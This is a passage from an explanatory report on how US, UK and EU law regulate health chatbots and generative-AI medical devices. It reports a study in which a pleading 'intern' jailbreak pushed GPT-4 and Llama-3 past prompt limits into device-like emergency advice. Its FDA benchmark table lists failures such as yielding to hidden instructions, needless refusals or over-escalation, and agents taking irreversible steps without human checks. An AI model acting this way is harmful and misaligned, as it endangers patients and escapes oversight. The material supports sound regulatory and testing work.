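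The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients. The statute refers to recommendations to "a health care professional", and the scheme relies on a trained person who can reject a bad suggestion. The FDA states that software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency will not necessarily pursue every such product, because it has separate policies that leave some low-risk software alone. The guidance is also not binding on the public or the FDA. It does not solve the disclaimer problem either, because the exclusion matters only for software whose intended use would otherwise make it a device.

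### Do general models behave like devices?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a general model from producing output like that of a regulated medical device. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision support tool that the FDA had not authorized, working in a doctor's office. The prompt forbade the models to replace the clinician's judgement or give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

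The team then made three requests in each of five specialties. The first was about preventive care and the second was about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose). The third was a mild jailbreak, a message designed to get round a model's instructions, in which the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and did not know what to do. The team ran each sequence five times because the answers vary, then repeated the whole experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance added to the prompt.

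| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from an "intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that a regulator could regard as the output of a device. Each is based on only 25 answers, so the differences between the models deserve little weight. The finding that the FDA's own examples did not reduce the share in emergencies is more informative.

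Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their list of selected recommendations, which includes Llama-3's suggestions of aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. But much of the other advice was sound, and some of it, such as giving naloxone to someone who has overdosed, suited an untrained bystander.

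Both models are now old, and the team used only prompts to control their output, whereas a developer can also filter answers or restrict the model's sources. The main result still holds under the FDA's newer guidance, which continues to treat support for time-critical decisions as a device function. The experiment did not show that OpenAI or Meta had broken the law, because it measured what the models produced, while the legal test is what their makers intended. It does show why a model's output can differ from its maker's intent, and why approving a model for one purpose may not confine it to that purpose.

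### One question, different chatbots

Freyer and colleagues gave the AI Doctor the case of a traveller with shortness of breath, chest pain, anxiety and nausea just after a long-haul flight. It suggested jet lag as the cause and proposed rest, fluids, light exercise and relaxation. The physicians who assessed the reply considered the advice dangerous because the symptoms could mean a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the traveller needed immediate care.

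A current general-purpose chatbot might well give the right answer, as ChatGPT Health did in the textbook emergencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. But device law does not require anyone to prove this before release, or to report the case to a regulator if the answer is wrong.

Now imagine that a hospital wants to offer a certified chatbot that tells adults with chest symptoms how urgently they need care. Nehme, Schneider and colleagues, in *Chatbots in medicine*, describe the steps under European and Swiss rules:

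1. The hospital defines the medical purpose and the intended users, and collects clinical evidence that the product achieves that purpose. This may require a trial.
2. It builds these requirements into the design, follows the standards for medical software, and verifies the product before anyone uses it.
3. It sends a technical file to a notified body, an organization that an EU country has designated to assess products. The notified body reviews the file and audits the hospital's quality management. Makers of devices in the lowest European risk class can skip this step and certify their own.
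4. Once it has a certificate, the hospital can apply the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU standards, and register the device with the authorities.
5. After release, it collects data on performance, reports incidents and corrects faults.
6. When it withdraws the chatbot, it preserves the integrity of the data and informs the people affected.

Setting up the quality management system alone can take three to twelve months, and certifying that system another one to three.

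The hospital could use retrieval-augmented generation to limit the chatbot to vetted texts. The software searches these texts for passages that match the question, and the model writes its reply from those passages. The traveller's symptoms should retrieve the passage on pulmonary embolism and produce advice to call an ambulance. A question about a rash should retrieve nothing and get no answer. The search can still miss the right passage, or the model can misstate it, so the clinical evidence has to cover the whole system.

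Geneva University Hospitals built confIAnce, Nehme and colleagues' own chatbot, to explain common and chronic illnesses to the public from a collection that the hospitals' doctors maintain. It does not interpret a user's data, offer a diagnosis or answer questions outside its scope. The team therefore classified it as a non-medical device, and it did not need certification as a medical one. If it told the traveller that these symptoms might mean a clot, that personal advice could make it a medical device. A hospital can thus avoid certification by limiting the help its chatbot offers, while a general-purpose chatbot can offer more help without certification because its maker disclaims any medical purpose.

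### Can approval cover open-ended software?

Regulators normally authorize a device for a particular use, but a language model will respond to almost anything. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that this conflicts with European device law, under which manufacturers are expected to define, estimate and reduce the risks of their products. A company cannot easily list the risks of a system with no fixed set of tasks. Frequent updates add to the difficulty because the model that passed the tests may not be the one in use a few months later.

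One reply is to make the product narrower, as Gilbert and colleagues advised. Freyer and colleagues note that a narrow task is also easier to test, because developers can identify in advance what counts as good performance. Narrowing the product seems right for a chatbot that a hospital or start-up builds for patients, but it does not address ChatGPT, which people value partly because it has no such limits.

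Weissman and colleagues considered approving "generalized" decision support without tying it to a particular condition. A regulator could also assess the company instead of each product. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to establish safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of conditions. The Paragon Health Institute proposes moving more of the oversight to after release, with periodic retesting or continuous monitoring for devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. The FDA already lets manufacturers get advance permission for a defined set of updates, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out.

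Under these ideas, regulators could conceivably approve a broad product, though not easily. The evidence would have to include tests with ordinary people using the chatbot, since the trial by Bean and colleagues found that a model's score when tested without users did not predict how well its users did. Gilbert and colleagues' safeguard, a clinician who makes the final decision, is also missing when someone asks for advice at home.

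Enforcement is a more immediate weakness. In November 2024 Freyer and colleagues searched app stores and the web and listed 16 health applications built on language models, some for patients and some for professionals. None had been approved as a medical device in the EU or the US. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* reports over 1,000 customized health chatbots in OpenAI's store, more than half with a professional title in their name or description. Not all of these products needed approval, but the intended-use test is supposed to catch claims like a medical title.

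### What people might lose

Critics of strict regulation argue that device rules are slow, costly and poorly suited to software that changes quickly. If companies responded by blocking health questions, people without easy access to a doctor would lose a source of information, and a bystander at an overdose might not get useful instructions.

In 2024 this loss would probably have been small, since people in Bean and colleagues' trial who relied on their usual sources did at least as well as those with a chatbot. But the objection has grown stronger as models have improved, and a rule that barred them from discussing any medical subject would now be hard to justify.

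The proposal need not have that effect. General health information does not require approval, as confIAnce shows. Freyer and colleagues also suggest that regulators could choose not to enforce the rules against some types of application, as the FDA already does for low-risk products. The hard cases are chatbots that advise a particular person about a possibly serious illness, because that advice is both the most useful and the most likely to cause harm.

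Approval would not guarantee that a chatbot improves anyone's health. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had tested only three of them for whether they could improve patients' health. Many manufacturers can enter the US market by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Approval also does not itself compensate injured patients, which is left to other laws, and chatbots need to comply with data protection law whether or not they are devices.

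### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA has since sought advice on replacing the framework it applied to chatbots in 2023. On 26 September 2025 it launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body without statutory powers. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

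The Commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, include a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). A staged rollout suits language models better than a single decision before sale, because earlier tests may not reveal errors that occur in conversations with real users. Stronger powers could help against apps like the AI Doctor. Neither measure would apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless the rules also covered products whose makers disclaim a medical purpose. The commissioners did discuss how to oversee AI systems sold directly to the public, according to minutes of the National AI Commission.

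The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). This is a political commitment and does not itself change the law, so it does not yet give companies new duties. At a conference in Boston later that month, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). The FDA had put forward its own ideas in August.

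## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA set out how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is 30 pages long and has 26 questions for the public.

The discussion paper ranks below guidance, which is also non-binding but sets out what the agency expects of companies. The FDA said that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance, changed no policy and did not indicate what evidence future applications should contain. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, judged that the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes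 but that the FDA may need new powers for the controls after sale.

Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm warned that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products, and it may do so again. Developers therefore have a reason to study the 2026 paper even though it is not binding.

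The paper also leaves the main problem with the intended-use test unresolved because, as Covington notes, the FDA did not explain which functions make a product a device.

### The two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives non-directive information, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease. At the next level, it gives action-directing information, such as an instruction to seek emergency care. Above that, it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the top it acts with full autonomy. The other axis measures the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

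Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, reproduces several of the agency's examples. Three of them show how the axes combine:

| Function | What the software does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Low |
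| Advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Gives action-directing information | High |
| Starts the orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke | Acts with full autonomy | High |

The chest pain advice is high-risk even though the software only produces words. Autonomy alone does not put a function in the highest-risk corner. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would rank below the stroke software, because a mistake would usually do less damage.

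Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The more independently the software acts, the fewer people can catch an error before it reaches the patient.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a company could not lower its product's position on the first axis by adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor." This is stricter than the intended-use test's treatment of disclaimers, but it applies only after a product has qualified as a device.

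Covington found two more gaps. The FDA did not explain how the grid relates to the three risk classes that US law already uses for devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A developer can therefore work out roughly where a chatbot belongs on the grid, but not what the FDA would require for it.

### Patients and long conversations

The FDA is considering whether functions aimed at patients carry more risk than those aimed at doctors, because patients are less likely to recognize a bad suggestion, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The test in which laypeople liked three chatbots about equally slightly supports this concern. The agency raised a similar question about general practitioners who use a tool in a specialist's field.

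The exclusion for clinical decision support rests on the same reasoning. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA acknowledged this overlap but did not change its policy on decision support.

Long conversations add a different risk, because a chatbot can move along the first axis, from giving general information to directing an action. Someone might ask what causes a tight chest and, ten messages later, ask whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations as a whole.

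It would also count both kinds of error, advising too little care and advising too much. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would waste patients' time and money and fill hospitals with people who did not need to be there.

### Examining a device like a doctor

No test can cover every question people might ask a chatbot, just as no exam can cover every case a doctor will see. Examiners therefore sample a doctor's knowledge and skills, senior colleagues supervise the first years of practice, and licensing bodies reassess doctors later. The FDA calls its version of this a competency-based approach. According to Innolitics, the academic work the agency cited includes a proposal to license clinical AI somewhat as states license physicians.

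The first part of the assessment is benchmarking, which means testing the device on large sets of cases without involving patients. The FDA proposed ten elements and would choose among them based on a device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | Reassures too readily; escalates too late as symptoms worsen |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Gives in to emotional pressure or hidden instructions; refuses questions it should answer |
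| Safety | Knowing its limits | Sounds certain about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Overlooks a drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Asks no follow-up questions; settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Gets a dose wrong for the patient's weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses language the patient cannot follow; invites too much trust |
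| Generalizability | Consistency | Changes its advice when the user rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Works less well for people with some accents, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agents | Planning and using tools | Ignores an error from a tool; takes an irreversible step without a human check |

The list covers the known weaknesses of chatbots well, including overconfidence and sensitivity to wording.

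The FDA would examine the finished product, including its instructions, sources and safeguards, rather than the foundation model alone. Device makers would set the test methods and passing scores in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer.

Innolitics has promoted automated graders since 2024. It argues that experts could grade 1,000 reports by hand instead of 10,000, then use those grades to train a model to grade the rest, which would make large tests affordable. But a grader that makes the same mistakes as the tested model will miss them, so human experts would still need to check a sample.

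A model may have seen publicly available test questions in training, or the questions may be so easy for current models that the scores no longer separate good products from bad. The questions may also differ greatly from what patients ask. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified independent organizations could maintain the test data and run part of the assessment.

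### Clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results would not be enough, because they may not reveal how a device performs in real use. Suppose a company has built a chatbot that tells adults with chest symptoms how urgently they need care. The FDA described five ways to confirm that it works, in rising order of rigor and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the chatbot on information from past patients and compares its advice with a reference answer. It can add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
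2. In a shadow deployment, the chatbot processes new cases in a working clinic, but nobody involved in the patients' care sees its advice.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the chatbot, much as they do in medical school exams.
4. Clinicians review how the chatbot handled real cases, with or without knowing where the advice came from.
5. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients and record what happens when the chatbot contributes to their care. Some of these studies would be randomized trials.

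The FDA said that not every device would need the fifth step. That step seems most justified when patients use a product alone. Old records cannot supply answers to a chatbot's follow-up questions. Actors can answer them, but they have learned which symptoms belong to the case, whereas participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out important symptoms.

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the agency also asked what to compare a device with. It suggested the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or a median clinician in practice. A chatbot could well outperform the median clinician and still fall short of the panel.

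How many test cases are needed is another open question, because missed emergencies may be rare and rare errors take many cases to rule out. If a chatbot misses none of 300 emergencies, the company can show with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

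Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring by the manufacturer after release. This may be the proposal with the largest practical effect.

To monitor a device, the manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or look for gradual changes in performance, known as drift. The FDA asked whether software agents could do some of this monitoring. It also asked how manufacturers should share the work with hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

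Innolitics strongly favors lighter premarket requirements in exchange for monitoring after launch. A premarket study examines one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch, and a small company has to pay for the study before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in lighter premarket rules, but its point about changing products is sound.

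However, early users bear the extra uncertainty, and monitoring works less well for a chatbot that people use at home. A reviewer who reads the conversation can see that the advice was bad, but not whether the person followed it or ended up in hospital. The arrangement would protect patients only if the manufacturer collected information on outcomes and the FDA acted quickly on bad results.

Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance let manufacturers fill some gaps with evidence gathered after release, but in Lenz's experience the device center has been reluctant to accept such evidence. The current quality management rules could also need revision. They require new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but a generative AI product may drift without any deliberate change.

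### Updates and the foundation model

A device can change because its maker updates the software, because the model keeps adapting, or because another company changes the foundation model the device is built on. The FDA is considering controls ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorization before the change takes effect.

The predetermined change control plan, the existing way to get advance permission for updates, falls between these. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. For the chest-symptom chatbot, a plan might allow new versions that pass the original benchmarks.

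Such a plan suits changes that the manufacturer controls, but it is harder to write for updates that a model supplier makes without warning. The agency asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to these updates, and mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require notice of changes, and the manufacturer could insist on a fixed version of the model. Innolitics has also proposed running the tests every night to catch unannounced changes by morning.

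Device makers also know little about how their suppliers built the models, a problem the MHRA warned about in 2023. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer such as OpenAI would give the agency confidential information on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and its commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing trade secrets.

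The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that the finished product worked. It is also unclear why developers would submit one voluntarily. The FDA acknowledged their "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make the scheme useful. Innolitics hopes device makers will prefer suppliers that have filed, but this would influence developers only if the device makers were important customers. Because the file is confidential, it would not help patients or outside researchers who want to know how a model works.

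### Agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, often with external tools. For example, it might read a patient's message, look up the latest blood test and change a prescription. If it makes an error when looking up the blood test, it bases the prescription change on that error, and the new prescription might reach the pharmacy before anyone checks it.

Covington reports that the FDA considers some AI agents to be devices, depending on what they do. The agency proposed no separate rules for agents, but it asked whether their autonomy, use of tools and reduced opportunity for human review call for additional testing or oversight. The benchmark element for agents is a partial answer, since it would check whether the software stops for human approval before taking an irreversible action.

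### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments on the discussion paper until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that organizations of clinicians and hospitals mostly urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. WHO had assigned duties on the same principle. This is a good argument for having developers test the model, but a hospital may be better placed to notice that a tool works badly in its own wards.

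The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. This is close to the FDA's own approach.

Device makers have tended to defend the existing system. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, their trade group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had sufficient tools for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In response to another FDA request, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements after release and said that duplicate rules could harm both safety and innovation, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported. These comments predate the discussion paper, but they suggest that manufacturers may be less willing to accept monitoring in return for relief before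 sale if only the monitoring becomes compulsory.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria for placing a product on them. Without them, two companies might classify similar products differently. The Chamber also feared that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design products to fit a category instead of addressing the risk. For example, a developer might replace "go to the emergency department" with "people with these symptoms often seek emergency care". The FDA plans to judge outputs by their substance to prevent this, but reviewers would need worked examples to do so consistently.

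The Chamber also objected to any presumption that a product is riskier because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is reasonable because a doctor can correct the first tool's mistakes at the appointment, but it is much less helpful for a chatbot that people consult instead of a doctor.

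The Chamber's third complaint was about the word "competency", which may suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. The Chamber preferred tests of defined tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the FDA would also choose its benchmarks to fit a device's intended use.

Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objected in the post *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the FDA's discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users. The benchmark on performance across groups could include them, but a manufacturer would have little reason to recruit them for testing unless the FDA asked.

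Specialists in device law raised other criticisms. Lenz argued that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. Manufacturers already have to verify that a device meets its specifications and validate that it meets users' needs. New terms could cause confusion when a company adds generative AI to a device with ordinary software and has to document both in one quality system.

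Lenz's more serious objection is that the FDA discussed how to measure performance but not how to write design inputs, the written requirements for what a device must do. A manufacturer normally starts with these requirements and derives its pass marks from them. The maker of the chest-symptom chatbot would have to specify which users and complaints it covers and what counts as an acceptable answer when the wording can vary endlessly. Lenz thought the question of how to write these requirements should arguably come first, and it is hard to see how a benchmark could have a meaningful pass mark without them.

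The comparison with doctors also raises a question of jurisdiction. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts doubted the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expected confusion between regulators. Software that examines and prescribes could fall under both the FDA and the state boards that license doctors.

### What the FDA has done since

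The FDA has not yet turned the paper into policy. In early October it included AI in its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would "inform the development of future guidance". Any such guidance would be soft law, and the agency might need Congress to act before it could impose the stronger forms of monitoring.

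For now, manufacturers have to use the existing routes to market, and at least one product built around a language model has been cleared that way. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc's software for a narrow function that clinicians supervise. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed medical protocol, so the agency did not have to judge open-ended medical advice.

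## The European Union: device law, the AI Act and product liability

The European Union (EU) already has binding law on many matters the FDA is still discussing. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the conditions for selling medical devices. The AI Act adds duties that increase with an AI system's risk. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products.

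Two hypothetical products help show how these laws fit together. A start-up sells a symptom checker, built on another company's language model, that tells people how urgently they need care. A large AI company offers a general-purpose chatbot whose terms exclude use for diagnosis or treatment. Either might tell someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within two days, and that person might follow the advice and suffer serious harm.

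### Device class and the notified body

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery (class IIb), or could cause death or irreversible deterioration (class III). Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb, and all other medical software is in class I.

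Only class I software can go on sale without approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body. From class IIa upwards, the higher the class, the more thoroughly the notified body examines the technical documentation.

The symptom checker cannot plausibly stay in class I, because its whole purpose is to inform decisions about care. Bad advice about an asthma attack can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. Under official guidance on software, the class also depends on how much a decision relies on the program's output and how serious the patient's condition is, so the start-up could argue for IIb or perhaps IIa. All three of these classes require a notified body.

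The general-purpose chatbot has no class, and needs no notified body, if its maker gives it no medical purpose.

### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

The AI Act relies on this classification. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside assessment. The MDR is one of these laws and requires a notified body to assess the symptom checker, so the symptom checker is high-risk.

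The European Commission published guidance on how the two laws interact, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), in June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's explanation for manufacturers, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not change their class under device law, so a class IIa symptom checker stays in class IIa. The guidance is not legally binding, and it predates the EU's July 2026 changes to the AI Act.

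The main duties for a high-risk system are these:

| Duty | What it means for the symptom checker |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the product's life, including risks from misuse |
| Data governance | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and look for bias |
| Documentation and logs | Describe how the system works and record events automatically |
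| Information for deployers | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks in its instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can monitor it and override or stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks |

The company also has to run a quality management system and monitor the product after release. OpenRegulatory notes that it can build all this into its existing device paperwork, as long as it meets both sets of requirements in full. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

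Human oversight is the hardest duty to apply to a product that people use alone. A hospital that offers the symptom checker is a deployer under the Act and must assign trained staff to oversee it, but a private person who downloads the app is not a deployer and could not oversee it anyway. For these users, the start-up would need another safeguard, such as nurses who review urgent conversations or a rule that stops the chatbot and displays the emergency number.

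The start-up also depends on information from the company that made its model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the AI Act on this point. The supplier of a general-purpose model and the maker of a high-risk product must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply, and either can be fined for failing to. This partly solves the problem of missing records that the MHRA described in 2023. If the start-up instead turns someone's finished chatbot into a symptom checker, the chatbot's provider must also share documentation and known failures, unless it has clearly specified in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

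### What the Act requires of general-purpose models and chatbots

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which are not made for one particular use. A company that releases such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data, have a copyright policy, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. The EU thus requires part of what the FDA's proposed master file would leave voluntary.

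Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious effects on public health. The code of practice that developers can follow concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a developer can probably meet these duties without testing the medical advice its model gives.

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to chatbots of every risk level. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule therefore matters mainly where people might mistake a chatbot for staff, as in a message window on a clinic's website. It does not require providers to disclose error rates.

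Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text in a form that other software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks may help trace copied text, but they will not help a patient decide whether to seek emergency care.

The Omnibus also settled who supervises the two imaginary products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility under the Act for a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model. It can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines. Medical devices are an exception, so the AI Office would supervise the general-purpose chatbot, while a national authority would supervise the symptom checker.

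### The dates in force

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the current dates are:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
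| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated text | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices and other Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |

The start-up may have to meet the earlier of the two high-risk deadlines, December 2027, because Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency health care. It is unclear whether this covers an app that people use at home or only tools for hospitals and ambulance services, so a careful company would plan for the earlier date.

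A product already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The start-up could therefore avoid the duties for a time by launching shortly before the deadline. This exemption may not last long for a chatbot, since replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

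The MDR already applies in full. Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the MDR is the main safeguard for users of the symptom checker, and users of the general-purpose chatbot have no comparable protection.

### Product liability for software

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides for compensation when defective products harm patients, whereas neither the MDR nor the AI Act sets up a general compensation scheme for injured patients. Inside Privacy, a law blog, explains that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault and that the Directive brings AI and other software into scope. Software counts as a product whether it is installed or used over the internet. Recoverable harm includes physical injury and medically recognized psychological injury.

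The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The previous rules still cover older products. The new rules could nevertheless apply to a chatbot that has been available for years, because the Directive treats a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, as a new release. Courts will have to decide which model updates are substantial.

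An AI company might argue that a chatbot's answer is information, not a product. The Directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the older directive, ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The comparison seems weak because the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot's software produces the advice itself. Still, the argument could succeed in some courts until the Court of Justice rules on it.

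A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A disclaimer may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but the Directive's introductory text says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use.

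### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult when the company holds the records and nobody can fully explain why the model produced a particular answer. The Directive deals with these two problems separately.

If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, this could include the conversation log, the model version in use, test results and earlier complaints. Reed Smith notes that courts must also be able to require a company to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form. Companies may have to compile or classify material to do this, so handing over thousands of unsorted files may not be enough.

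The claimant can also benefit from several presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
- It presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- It presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
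- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

The last presumption is the most useful for language models. If the claimant's expert gives the same version of the chatbot the same description of an asthma attack 50 times, and 30 answers recommend waiting two days, a defect is likely. The claimant would still need medical evidence that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm.

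The second presumption links liability to the other two laws. If the symptom checker breaks a relevant safety requirement of the MDR, the breach helps an injured user in court. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties could help in the same way, but only once those duties apply. By postponing them, the Omnibus also delayed this help for claimants.

The Directive lets manufacturers avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for chatbots, because researchers have documented for years that chatbots miss emergencies.

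### Which states have adopted the Directive

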